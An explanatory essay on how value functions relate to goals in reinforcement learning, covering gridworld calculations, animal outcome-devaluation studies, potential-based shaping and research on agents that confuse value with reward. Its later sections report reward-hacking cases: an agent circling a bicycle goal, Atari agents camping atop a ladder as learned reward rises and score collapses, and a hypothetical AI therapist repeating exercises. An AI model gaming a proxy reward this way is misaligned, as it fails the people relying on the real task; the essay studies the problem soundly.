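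An ordinary value function could explain these responses if people simply found it rewarding to pick up the package. To check, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues asked 22 participants to choose between two packages. Their choices depended strongly on the total distance, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. The samples were small, and the researchers acknowledge that other explanations of the brain responses are possible. Still, the experiment separates two quantities that a person might track, the distance to the package and the total distance, and a value function for the whole delivery reflects only the second.

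### The same values from different rewards

The table doesn't even show that the agent is trying to reach the goal. Suppose the designer changes the reward for each move to the original value of the present cell minus 0.9 times the original value of the next one. Good moves earn the same reward as before, which is 0 on the way and 1 on entering the goal. Bad moves now earn exactly enough to make up for the loss. Pushing against the wall at the start, for example, earns 0.043 each time, and doing so forever is worth 0.430. Every policy is now equally good, so the agent no longer has any reason to go to the doorway, even though V* is the same as before in every cell and still rises towards it.

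Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a bonus for varying their actions in addition to the usual reward. They prove that in any environment, for any policy that gives every action some chance and any function of the states, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and gives it that function as its values. So knowing the environment and the agent's values doesn't narrow down its policy unless one also knows something about the reward.

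*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when the reward depends only on the state, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward, given the policy and the environment's transitions. The table of values includes neither the policy nor the transitions, so it is not enough on its own to recover the reward in this way.

### A map without marked points

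A defender can reply that no state has to stand out, because the map is supposed to be distributed over the whole state space and the information lies in the differences in value between neighbouring states. On this view, the value of 1.0 at (7,3) is useful to an agent that is already there, because the goal is one step away, but it doesn't mean that an agent elsewhere should go there.

This mostly describes the agent's behavior correctly. With the original reward, a flat agent can go through the doorway without having it marked as a subgoal, and if something pushes the agent off its route, the values of nearby states still guide it. The argument that an agent can treat the states on a line as nearby targets also holds, because it doesn't require any of those states to be special. But the compensated agent shows that differences in value are a reliable guide only when combined with the rewards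 for each move.

But the differences don't identify the doorway either. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) looks for states where the choice of action matters most, by measuring how much the expected return varies between actions. At the doorway, the four moves are worth 0.656, 0.590, 0.531 and 0.531, with a variance of 0.0026. At (7,3), an irrelevant corner, they are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, with a higher variance of 0.0045. A wrong move at the doorway adds at most two steps, since the agent can turn round. The paper criticises methods that look for bottlenecks on the same grounds, because they can select states where the agent can recover from a mistake by retracing its path.

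The distributed reading also loses most of what makes subgoals useful as a description. The values steer the agent towards every intermediate cell on a best route, so each of these cells counts as an implicit subgoal, and a map of all of them is hard to tell apart from a policy. When someone fetches a spoon, the goal of getting it groups many small movements together and marks when they are finished. Differences in value between neighbouring states don't group steps in this way or show which steps the agent could skip.

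Differences in value between neighbouring cells also have to be large enough for the agent to detect. At the start of the two rooms, the next cell on a best route is worth 0.048 more than the current one. Fifty steps from a goal, with the same discount, the difference would be about 0.0006, and a small error in either value could reverse it. *Goal-Reaching Policy Learning from Non-Expert Observations via Effective Subgoal Guidance* (2024) describes this problem in learned value functions, where differences fade and estimates become noisier as the goal gets further away. Its method gives the agent nearby subgoals, which produce clearer differences.

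Jurgenson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for environments where each move has only one possible outcome. If an agent follows approximate values one step at a time, its route is, in the worst case, worse than the best one by an amount that grows as N², where N is the route's length. If the agent repeatedly splits the route at intermediate states instead, that amount grows only as N log N. With exact values, both methods would find the best route.

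## Is valuing a state the same as having it as a goal?

The values in the two rooms lead a flat agent through the doorway. Is reaching the doorway one of its goals? Everyday language doesn't help much, because someone going out for chocolate will say she "wants" both her car keys and the chocolate. But she would leave the keys at home if the shop had no chocolate, so what an agent does when circumstances change can help answer the question.

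### Penicillin and car doors

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, argues that confusing terminal goals (ends) with instrumental goals (means) is a type error, like using one kind of data in a program where another is required.

His main example is a man whose sister has pneumonia. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. These scores apply to actions and are a different kind of quantity from the utilities of outcomes, even though both are numbers. The calculation doesn't give penicillin a utility of its own. If the man came to believe that penicillin would kill his sister, he would try to keep it away from her,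 but his utilities would be the same as before.

Instrumental values don't appear in this simple model, because each action leads straight to an outcome. They appear when a planner works in stages. Suppose a state B tends to lead to C, no matter how B is reached. A planner who wants C can first work out that B leads to C, and then look for an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky regards B's instrumental value as an aid to this computation, one the planner should drop wherever B doesn't lead to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket needs to get into her car, but she wouldn't rip off the door with a steam shovel to do it, because getting in that way wouldn't serve the trip.

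His condition that it shouldn't matter how one gets to B is close to the Bellman equation's condition that a state must contain everything relevant about the past. The doorway cell fails this condition when the agent is rewarded at the goal only if it has the key.

In the two rooms, the reward of 1 corresponds to utility, and the doorway's value of 0.656 corresponds to expected utility, attached to a state instead of an action. A value is an amount of expected reward, so the Bellman equation can add rewards to discounted values, and the agent chooses its moves by the total alone. The doorway's own reward is zero, but that doesn't seem to make its value the wrong type of thing to be a goal. The values in the left-hand room are also the same whether the reward lies beyond the doorway or the designer gives a reward of 0.656 at the doorway itself, so nobody could tell from them alone whether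 the agent seeks the doorway as an end or as a means.

Some writers on AI alignment distinguish two senses of "goal", a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between ends and means. A *target state* is a state the agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A *success metric* is the quantity the agent uses to judge how good states are, such as the reward signal the ice cream causes in the brain. An agent usually acquires target states by optimising a success metric. A value function relates to both because it estimates how much of the metric each state will lead to, and the agent then heads for states with high estimates.

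On this view, terminal and instrumental goals are both kinds of target state, and the distinction between them applies only to agents whose plans contain ends and means. It probably doesn't apply to fruit flies, which learn from rewards but don't plan. By the same standard, the doorway could be a target state for a flat agent with cached values, but it would be odd to call it an instrumental goal.

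### When a means acquires its own value

Byrnes links values and goals more closely. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he treats an agent's learned value function as a description of its desires, where a desire is anything that leads it to do one thing rather than another. He pictures a reward-trained planner as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires whenever they disagree with the reward. Between edits, the agent pursues the desires it has. He concludes that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximise reward.

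Byrnes also doubts that the brain stores preferences for means and for ends differently. When he first had a smartphone, he sometimes took it out of his pocket, but only because he wanted to check Twitter. After enough repetitions, his brain had attached value to the act of taking it out, and he began to do so without knowing why.

He still calls this an instrumental preference, but "instrumental" can describe either where a value came from or what it depends on now. Reaching for the phone acquired its value from Twitter, so it is instrumental in origin, but the preference might still survive the end of Twitter. This possibility matters to Yudkowsky because he holds that instrumental values should change as soon as beliefs about their consequences do. He agrees that human brains blur the distinction. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of moral belief,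 he writes, although the first may depend entirely on the second. He and Byrnes therefore largely agree about brains, but they disagree about whether anything a brain values in this way should be called a goal.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) defines human values through the brain's value function. He suggests that people form concepts covering situations in which they have received rewards, and that these concepts acquire positive or negative feelings that at least partly encode the value function. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest one. This resembles how a learning agent passes value back from a state to the states before it.

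Sotala still distinguishes means from ends. He calls a value intrinsic if it would remain after its link to the original source of reward was cut, and instrumental if it would then lose its appeal. But which one a value seems to be depends on how long one waits. An agent with cached values goes on valuing the doorway for some time after the goal has stopped giving reward, so the doorway would look like an intrinsic value at first and an instrumental one later.

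One piece of Sotala's evidence is also hard to explain by caching. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but when deprived of salt they begin to want it, even if they have never tasted it while deprived. Sotala takes this as a sign that the brain can recompute values to suit the body's needs. A simple table of values learned from experience could not produce this change. Sotala also says that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that the brain may have several learning mechanisms of this kind.

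In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Haas (2023) makes the broader claim that minds constantly assess things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. She defends this as an addition to the usual picture of the mind as a thinking machine, but does not defend the stronger thesis that evaluation comes before perception and thought. Her example of a means is grinding coffee beans, which has value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee, though only the drinking is rewarding.

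If Haas is right, people value many things that nobody would call their goals. In experiments on binocular rivalry, researchers show a different image to each eye, and the viewer sees the two images alternate. People are more likely to see an image that earlier rewards have made valuable, though they needn't be trying to see it. Haas describes valuation as a mechanism that works below the level of a person's intentions, but she also says that it depends on goals. Coffee, for example, is valuable in the morning to someone who wants a productive day and worthless late at night to someone who wants to sleep. Her account supports the idea that valuing happens throughout the mind, but it takes goals as given rather than reducing them to values.

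### Testing for a goal in the two rooms

A few changes to the rooms can show whether an agent seeks the doorway as a means to the goal or for its own sake. If the doorway is a means, the agent should lose interest in it when the goal no longer brings reward, find another way to it when the usual path is blocked, and move on once it arrives. An agent that seeks the doorway for its own sake should keep going there whatever happens to the goal, and stay there if it can.

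Three agents, all trained in the original rooms, can take these tests. A *caching agent* stores the Q* value of each move in each cell and picks the move with the highest value. A *planning agent* has a map and a record of the reward's location, and replans its route at every step. A *subgoal agent* also has a map, but its designer has told it to reach the doorway first and the goal second, and it plans only as far as its current target.

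| | Gives up the doorway when the goal stops paying? | Finds another way to the doorway? | Stays at the doorway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway sought for itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doorway sought as a means | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caching agent | Only after relearning | By trial and error | No |
| Planning agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subgoal agent | Only if something resets its target | Yes | No |

To devalue the goal, the designer removes the reward at (6,3), places each agent at (5,3), and lets it step into the goal. The caching agent updates only its entry for moving east from (5,3), which falls from 1 to 0 with a step size of 1. Its entries for the left room are unchanged, so when the designer returns it to the start, it walks to the doorway in four moves and continues into the right room. It could have made the same first eight moves when the goal was still rewarded.

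The planning agent changes its record of the goal's reward to 0, which makes every route from the start worth 0. It then has no reason to go to the doorway, and even a slight penalty for walking would keep it where it is. The subgoal agent has the same information, but its current target is the doorway, so it goes there unless whatever sets its targets uses that information. An agent with an explicit subgoal may therefore keep pursuing it after it becomes pointless.

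The caching agent stops heading for the doorway only after the loss of the reward has spread back through its stored values. Suppose a computer repeats the sweeps that built the table of state values, starting from the old values but with the goal's reward set to 0. After four sweeps, the doorway cell and all 11 open cells of the right room have a value of 0.656, while the other eight cells, all in the left room, still have their old values. The table now leads an agent from the start to the doorway but no further, because moving east from there is worth the same as pushing against the south wall. It takes eight sweeps for all 20 cells to reach the same value, 0.430, at which point the table no longer favors any move. Each further sweep reduces every value by a tenth. An agent that learned from its own steps would probably take longer, since it corrects one entry at a time.

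For the blocked path, suppose the agent is at (3,3) and the designer has filled in the cell below it, (3,2). The agent can still reach the doorway in four moves by going west, south twice, and east. The planning agent and the subgoal agent take this route as soon as the change is on their maps. The caching agent's highest entry, 0.531, is for moving south, so it pushes against the blocked cell. If its values are frozen, it keeps pushing forever. If it keeps learning, with a step size of 1, it must make at least four moves into walls before it values going west as highly as pushing south again.

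The caching agent does much better if the designer moves it without changing the room. Its values lead it to the doorway by a shortest route from any open cell on the left, so someone who tested it only by changing its starting point would conclude that it was looking for the doorway. It can start from anywhere in the layout it learned, but it needs more experience to adjust to a new one.

The planning agent also stops heading for the doorway if a better route opens. With a second opening between (3,3) and (4,3), it plans a route that never goes near the old doorway. The subgoal agent still goes to the old doorway first. So does the caching agent, because its stored value for moving east from (3,3), where there used to be a wall, is only 0.478. The planning agent treats the doorway as Yudkowsky says a means should be treated, without keeping a lasting record that the doorway is valuable.

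None of the three agents stays at the doorway. The caching agent moves on because its highest entry there is for going east. The subgoal agent switches to its next target when it arrives. Staying would be evidence that the doorway was an end in itself, though badly designed or badly trained agents sometimes stay at a state that is only a means to an end. Moving on isn't evidence against the doorway being an intermediate goal, since people also move on after reaching one, as when someone fetches a spoon and leaves the drawer.

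### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists have used tests like these on animals for decades. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace them to a disagreement between two early theories of learning. Edward Tolman believed that animals learn which outcome an action produces. If so, they should stop acting when they no longer want the outcome or when the action no longer produces it. Edward Thorndike believed that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so the response should continue in both cases. Anthony Dickinson later included both kinds of sensitivity in a definition of goal-directed action. In a passage that *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes, he says an action qualifies if it results from representing both what the action causes and how much that outcome is worth now.

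The early work used mazes. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, it is hard to control which cues an animal responds to while it moves through a maze, and animals may have special mechanisms for dealing with space, or may simply approach things they associate with food. Experimenters therefore turned to levers.

The standard experiment is *outcome devaluation*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray to collect a pellet. With the lever removed, the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less than rats whose food was not devalued, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with what it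 had since learned about the food.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes one version of this experiment. On three days, rats received 40 free food deliveries. Immediately afterwards, one group received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other received harmless saline. A day after the last injection, both groups had ten minutes with the lever and no food. The next day, the rats could earn food again for 15 minutes, so the experimenters could check that the food had lost its appeal.

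Whether rats work less for devalued food depends on their training, according to results summarised by Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they press about as much as rats whose food has not been devalued. Extensively trained rats remain sensitive to devaluation if they have two actions that earn different foods. They also remain sensitive at the food tray, the last step before eating, although in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, this result was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups.

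Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain area that researchers associate with habits, stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, removes this sensitivity even after moderate training. The two ways of responding therefore seem to depend on partly separate systems, each able to control behaviour when the other fails.

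*Stimulus control of habits* reports a more recent experiment in which the same rats showed both halves of the caching agent's behaviour. The rats learned that each signal went with one of two levers. Lithium chloride then made one group avoid the sucrose pellets they had been earning. When the levers delivered nothing, both groups pressed the correct lever more than the wrong one, and devaluation had no detectable effect (p above 0.40). When the levers delivered pellets again, the group with the aversion pressed much less than the control group (p below 0.001). The aversion affected pressing only once the presses had delivered pellets, which fits a stored value that changes only with new experience. However, finding no effect in a small experiment is weaker evidence than the clear difference that followed.

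Persistence can have other causes. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that states such as hunger and thirst control goal-directed actions through two processes. One works through cues that the animal associates with the food, and the other is *incentive learning*, in which the animal learns how good a food is in its present condition by eating it in that condition. In several experiments with sucrose, rats that had been ill reduced their pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test, though later work questioned whether this second taste is always necessary. A rat that hasn't tasted the sucrose again may be planning correctly with an outdated value for the food, like a planning agent that hasn't learned that the reward is missing.

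*Hierarchical Action Control* points out that showing an action is a habit is harder than the simple tests suggest. With long practice, a rat might join pressing and collecting into a single sequence that runs to the end once begun. It could choose the sequence to get the food and still appear insensitive while carrying it out. The subgoal agent raises the same difficulty, because someone who watched only its walk to the doorway after the goal had stopped giving reward could easily mistake it for the caching agent.

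### Why the brain might use both methods

Daw and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that contains a planner and a cache. The planner learns a tree of what each action leads to and searches that tree when the animal has to choose. The cache stores one number for each action and updates it by temporal-difference learning. Both systems estimate how likely an action is to lead to a valued reward, and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the simulated animal uses the estimate from the more certain system.

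Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the cache's, because one new experience can immediately affect the planner's estimates for every action on the way to the reward. In the cache, the same experience has to pass back step by step. But the planner has to take shortcuts when searching a large tree, so the model adds some error for every step of search. The cache avoids this error by looking up its answer. After enough training, the cache's estimate therefore becomes more certain for the lever, which is two actions away from the food, and the simulated animal stops responding to devaluation. The planner's estimate remains more certain for the food tray, which is one action away. It also remains more certain when there are two actions and two foods, because the animal has less experience of each.

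These results are averages over 250 simulated runs for the single lever and 1,000 for the two-action task. They reproduce the pattern in the rats, but Daw and colleagues designed the model to explain results they already knew, and did not try to match exact response rates. They also make a riskier prediction, that rats whose caching system doesn't work should respond to devaluation without a second taste of the devalued food. On their account, the second taste helps because it makes the planner more certain, not because the planner needs it to learn the food's new worth.

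The effect of distance fits poorly with the subgoal thesis. Intermediate goals should be most useful when the reward is far away. In the model, planning is least reliable for actions far from the reward, so cached values tend to control them, and these actions continue longest after the reward has lost its worth. Kool et al. (2018) describe the underlying trade-off. A planner doesn't have to store values and can change its behaviour without relearning everything, but it needs more time and computing power than an agent that looks values up.

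### Persistence without a reason

A cached value resembles a goal because both can keep an agent moving in one direction for a long time, through setbacks and from different starting points. Daw and colleagues add that both of their systems pursue the same ends, so the cache isn't an impulsive system working against a rational planner. It may even do better than the planner on a well-practised task in a stable world. Anyone who calls the doorway a goal of the caching agent can say that the agent goes there because doing so has led to reward, and that its values exist for this purpose.

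But the agent persists only because its information is incomplete. Its entry for moving south from (3,3) is 0.531, and nothing in the entry shows that this number comes from a reward at (6,3), seven steps away. When that reward disappears, the agent cannot tell which entries depended on it, so it keeps the doorway's value until it can recalculate it. An agent rewarded at the doorway itself would persist because the doorway's worth had never depended on the goal.

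These two agents behave differently with longer experience. If the caching agent keeps learning and keeps finding no reward, its values fall towards zero and it stops favouring the doorway, while the agent rewarded at the doorway keeps going there. The same reasoning applies to Byrnes's phone example. If Twitter closed, a preference that was only a cached value should survive the first disappointments and then fade. If it never faded, reaching for the phone would have become rewarding in some other way, or an end in itself.

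A cached value can come closer to being a goal when an agent combines it with planning. In experiments on *conditioned reinforcement*, animals learn a new action to obtain a cue, such as a light or a sound, that was previously paired with food. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that animals can learn this way even after the food has lost its value. A habit of pressing a particular lever cannot explain this, since the action is new. Daw and colleagues suggest that the planner may predict that the new action will produce the cue, then use the cue's cached value.

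The equivalent in the two rooms is an agent that has a good map, searches four moves ahead and scores the final cells by their cached values. At the start, its best plan ends at the doorway, as it would if the goal still gave a reward. If the designer fills in (3,2) while the agent is at (3,3), the agent immediately takes the detour through (2,1), because the doorway is still the highest-valued cell within four moves. It handles the obstacle as well as the planning agent does, but like the caching agent, it heads for the doorway because of a reward that no longer exists.

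## What happens when a means is treated as an end?

An agent with cached values stops heading for the doorway after enough experience of reaching the goal without reward. If its designer had rewarded it for being in the doorway, it would never stop. This mistake is easy to make because rewards and values are both numbers that a designer can attach to a state. Since the doorway has a value of 0.656, giving the agent a reward of 0.656 for standing there may look like a harmless hint.

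### Paying the agent for its values

Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for entering the goal and adds another reward after every move, equal to V* of the cell where the agent ends up. The goal's own value is zero, so entering it still earns 1. An agent at (7,3), in the corner beside the goal, can take that 1 and end the episode. It can also push against the outer wall, stay where it is, and earn 1 on every step:

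1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Waiting beside the goal is therefore worth ten times as much as reaching it. From the start, the best plan is now to walk eight steps to (5,3), one step short of the goal, and push against the wall there forever. This plan is worth 8.13, while walking the same eight steps and then entering the goal is worth 4.26.

Rewarding the agent for the value of each cell it enters counts the same reward many times. Every cell on the way to (5,3) is valuable only because of the single reward of 1 at the goal, but the agent is credited with that reward again on each step. This is like expecting $1,000 because you thought about a coming $100 cheque on ten different days.

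In an earlier version of the two rooms, the designer gave a reward of 0.656 at the doorway. This did no harm, because the episode ended there and the agent could collect the reward only once. If the episode instead continues and the agent earns a bonus b on every step that ends in the doorway cell, it can push against the south wall and collect 10b in total, while leaving for the goal is worth 0.656. It will stay if b is more than 0.0656, a tenth of the doorway's value. In general, an agent that can remain in a state will stay there if the bonus for each step exceeds 1 − γ times the state's value. A smaller error in the reward can therefore distract an agent that gives more weight to the distant future, and with γ at 0.99, a bonus just over a hundredth of the state's value is enough.

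### Paying for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to reward progress without this side effect. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent an extra reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. It pays for changes in potential, so an agent that goes back loses what it gained by going forward.

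If V* is the potential in the two rooms, an agent that steps back from the doorway to (2,1) earns 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656, or −0.125. Stepping forward again earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.590, or 0. The round trip therefore loses 0.125, whereas the same two steps earned 1.247 before discounting when the designer used the values themselves as rewards. Waiting at (7,3) now loses 0.1 a step, for a discounted total of 1 if the agent waits forever. Entering the goal from there earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1, or 0, so the agent enters rather than waits.

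To see why this works in general, add up the extra rewards along any path, with the usual discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. Every later term except the last cancels in the same way, making this a telescoping sum, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first of these two terms vanishes if the agent goes on forever, because γⁿ approaches zero, or if the agent reaches the goal, because the potential there is zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. At (7,3), entering the goal was worth 1 and waiting was worth 0, and with shaping they are worth 0 and −1.

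The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. If the designer gave the goal a potential of −2, entering it from (7,3) would earn 1 − 1.8 − 1 = −1.8, and the agent would prefer to wait.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse unless one assumes something about the environment. In the two rooms, for example, a doorway bonus of 0.05 does no harm because it is below the threshold of 0.0656. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

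A designer who doesn't know V* can use a rougher potential. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. In the two rooms, the designer could set the potential to 0.5 in every cell of the right room except the goal, and to 0 everywhere else. Crossing to the right would then earn an extra 0.45 and going back would cost 0.5, so the agent would be rewarded for reaching the right room but would gain nothing by going back and crossing again.

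Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to extra rewards that don't have this form. Marklund and colleagues describe one from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, repeatedly moving closer without arriving. If the extra reward had been the change in a potential, the agent would have lost on one side of the circle roughly what it earned on the other.

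Shaping is also closely related to the value function. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values set from the same potential. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A hint that the doorway is a good place to be can therefore go directly into the agent's initial values, which is one of the places Sutton and Barto suggest for such knowledge. Experience will correct a wrong hint there, but it cannot correct one written into the reward, because the reward is what the agent learns to obtain.

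### A small mistake with three states

Even a small amount of value mixed into the reward can cause serious trouble. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a reward that slightly favours good intermediate states leads to the worst possible behaviour, rather than just encouraging the agent to do the task as a person would.

Their agent moves between three states and has two actions, *move* and *stay*. The "common state" has a reward of 0. If the agent chooses *move* in this state, it has a small chance ε of reaching the "instrumental goal" and otherwise remains where it is. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there, *move* takes the agent to the "terminal goal", while *stay* keeps it in place. The terminal goal has a large reward M, and the agent always returns from it to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average reward per step,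 without discounting.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The intended policy is to move every time. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer trains the agent on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true one, that is correct except that it pays 5 at the instrumental goal:

| Policy | Average by the proxy | True average |
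|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | 5 | −1 |

The agent will go to the instrumental goal and stay there. No policy can have a true average reward below −1, because no state has a lower reward. The proxy reward doesn't have to be as high as 5 to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues derive a condition for their example that puts the break-even point at 0.99, less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal.

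They call this kind of error *conflation* of reward and value. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if there are constants c > 0 and k such that, for every state,

c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V*(s)

where β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change which policies have the higher average. If β is 1, the agent is simply paid the value function. Since there is no discounting, V* here means the expected total by which future rewards exceed the best average.

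If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal in the example has a value of 97.1 and the terminal goal has a value of 99.0. Their rewards differ by 101 but their values differ by only about 2, because an agent at the instrumental goal has already done nearly all the waiting. Mixing in a little V* therefore raises the instrumental goal's proxy reward a lot. A proxy reward of 5 there corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and a β just above 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay.

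Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best by the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3, but the failure can occur at a much smaller M. When β is 0.06, the proof requires M to be above 2,500, yet the agent in the example already fails at 100.

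Marklund and colleagues think that two properties of the environment are responsible:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

Removing either property from the example makes the proxy harmless. If moving out of the common state always succeeded, a round trip would take three steps and earn 35 per step by the proxy, so the agent would have no reason to settle for 5. If the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, it would have to go on to the terminal goal whatever reward the proxy gave. The two rooms have both properties, since the goal ends the episode and the agent can stay in (7,3) indefinitely.

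Potential-based shaping would be safe here too. With V* as the potential and no discount, the agent would earn an extra 97.1 for entering the instrumental goal and 2.0 for moving on to the terminal goal, then lose 99.0 on returning to the common state. These amounts cancel over a round trip. An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would get nothing extra and would still lose 1 on every step.

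The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. For more realistic environments they rely on an intuitive sense of conflation, so the claim that the problem is widespread has much less support than the claim that it can happen.

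### Learning rewards from people's choices

Designers who cannot write down a good reward often try to learn one from people's choices, which can unintentionally conflate means with ends. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The assistant can't tell which from the choice alone, but to help her, it should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

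In a common method for learning rewards, a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. An algorithm then looks for the rewards that best explain the person's choices, assuming that the chance of choosing a clip depends on the total reward in it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the problem with this assumption using a robot on a grid that has treasure in one corner. Under this assumption, a person would be indifferent between any two clips in which the robot fails to reach the treasure, since neither contains any reward. But people would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

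When a means is treated as an end, the learned reward can be exactly V* plus a constant, as Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues shows. The theorem assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. It also assumes that each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that there is unlimited data.

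The proof compares two moves from the same state. That state's reward cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the moves end. The algorithm assumes the choice depends on the difference in *reward* between those states, so it can match how often people choose each move only if its reward differences equal people's value differences. Chains of comparisons extend this equality to every pair of states. In the two rooms, people watching an agent at (2,1) would rather see it step to the doorway than to (1,1), so the algorithm would conclude that the doorway is rewarding in itself.

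An agent trained on such a reward in the three-state example again stays at the instrumental goal. This time, with ε at 0.01, M only has to be above about 1.01. Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips don't solve the problem, because the algorithm then learns a mixture of reward and value.

The algorithm has still learned something useful, since we can calculate the rewards from the values if we know the policy and where each move leads. The instrumental goal's value, minus the next state's value, plus the average reward per step, is 97.06 − 99.03 + 0.97 = −1, the correct reward. The mistake is to use the values as if they were rewards, much as we would expect from Yudkowsky's type error.

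Van Roy describes a remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024, an algorithm that learns both the reward function and the value function from people's choices. It assumes that people judge clips by reward and expected value together, and it should help if they do. Marklund and colleagues caution that perfectly separating ends from means may be too difficult, and in their example mixing the two slightly is enough to cause failure.

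People's choices may also reflect something other than value. Marklund and colleagues discuss work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on learned rewards that measure how much worse a move is than the best available one. In the two rooms, the shaped reward measures exactly this when V* is the potential, because the best moves earn 0 and all others earn less. Using this quantity as a reward preserves the best policies, but agents in Knox and colleagues' experiments did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it.

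In one hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer and longer periods. Suppose the system learns its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts and comes to treat each short success as rewarding. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the policy that earns the most learned reward might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the problem could recur with the next intermediate step.

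### An agent at the top of a ladder

Marklund and colleagues' main evidence from a real system comes from an experiment with Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. A neural network, the reward model, was trained to assign rewards using comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, and most agents also learned from an expert player's demonstrations. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of people, so the researchers could run many more experiments.

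The comparisons normally continued while the agent trained. To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took some from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. A finished reward model should make the task easier to learn, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen model's predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed.

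In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which one of the new agents climbs to the top rung and stays there. The reward model gives it a high reward as it climbs. In Private Eye, another agent walks back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. The researchers regard both behaviors as conflation, since the top of the ladder, like the instrumental goal in their example, is a valuable place where the agent can stay indefinitely.

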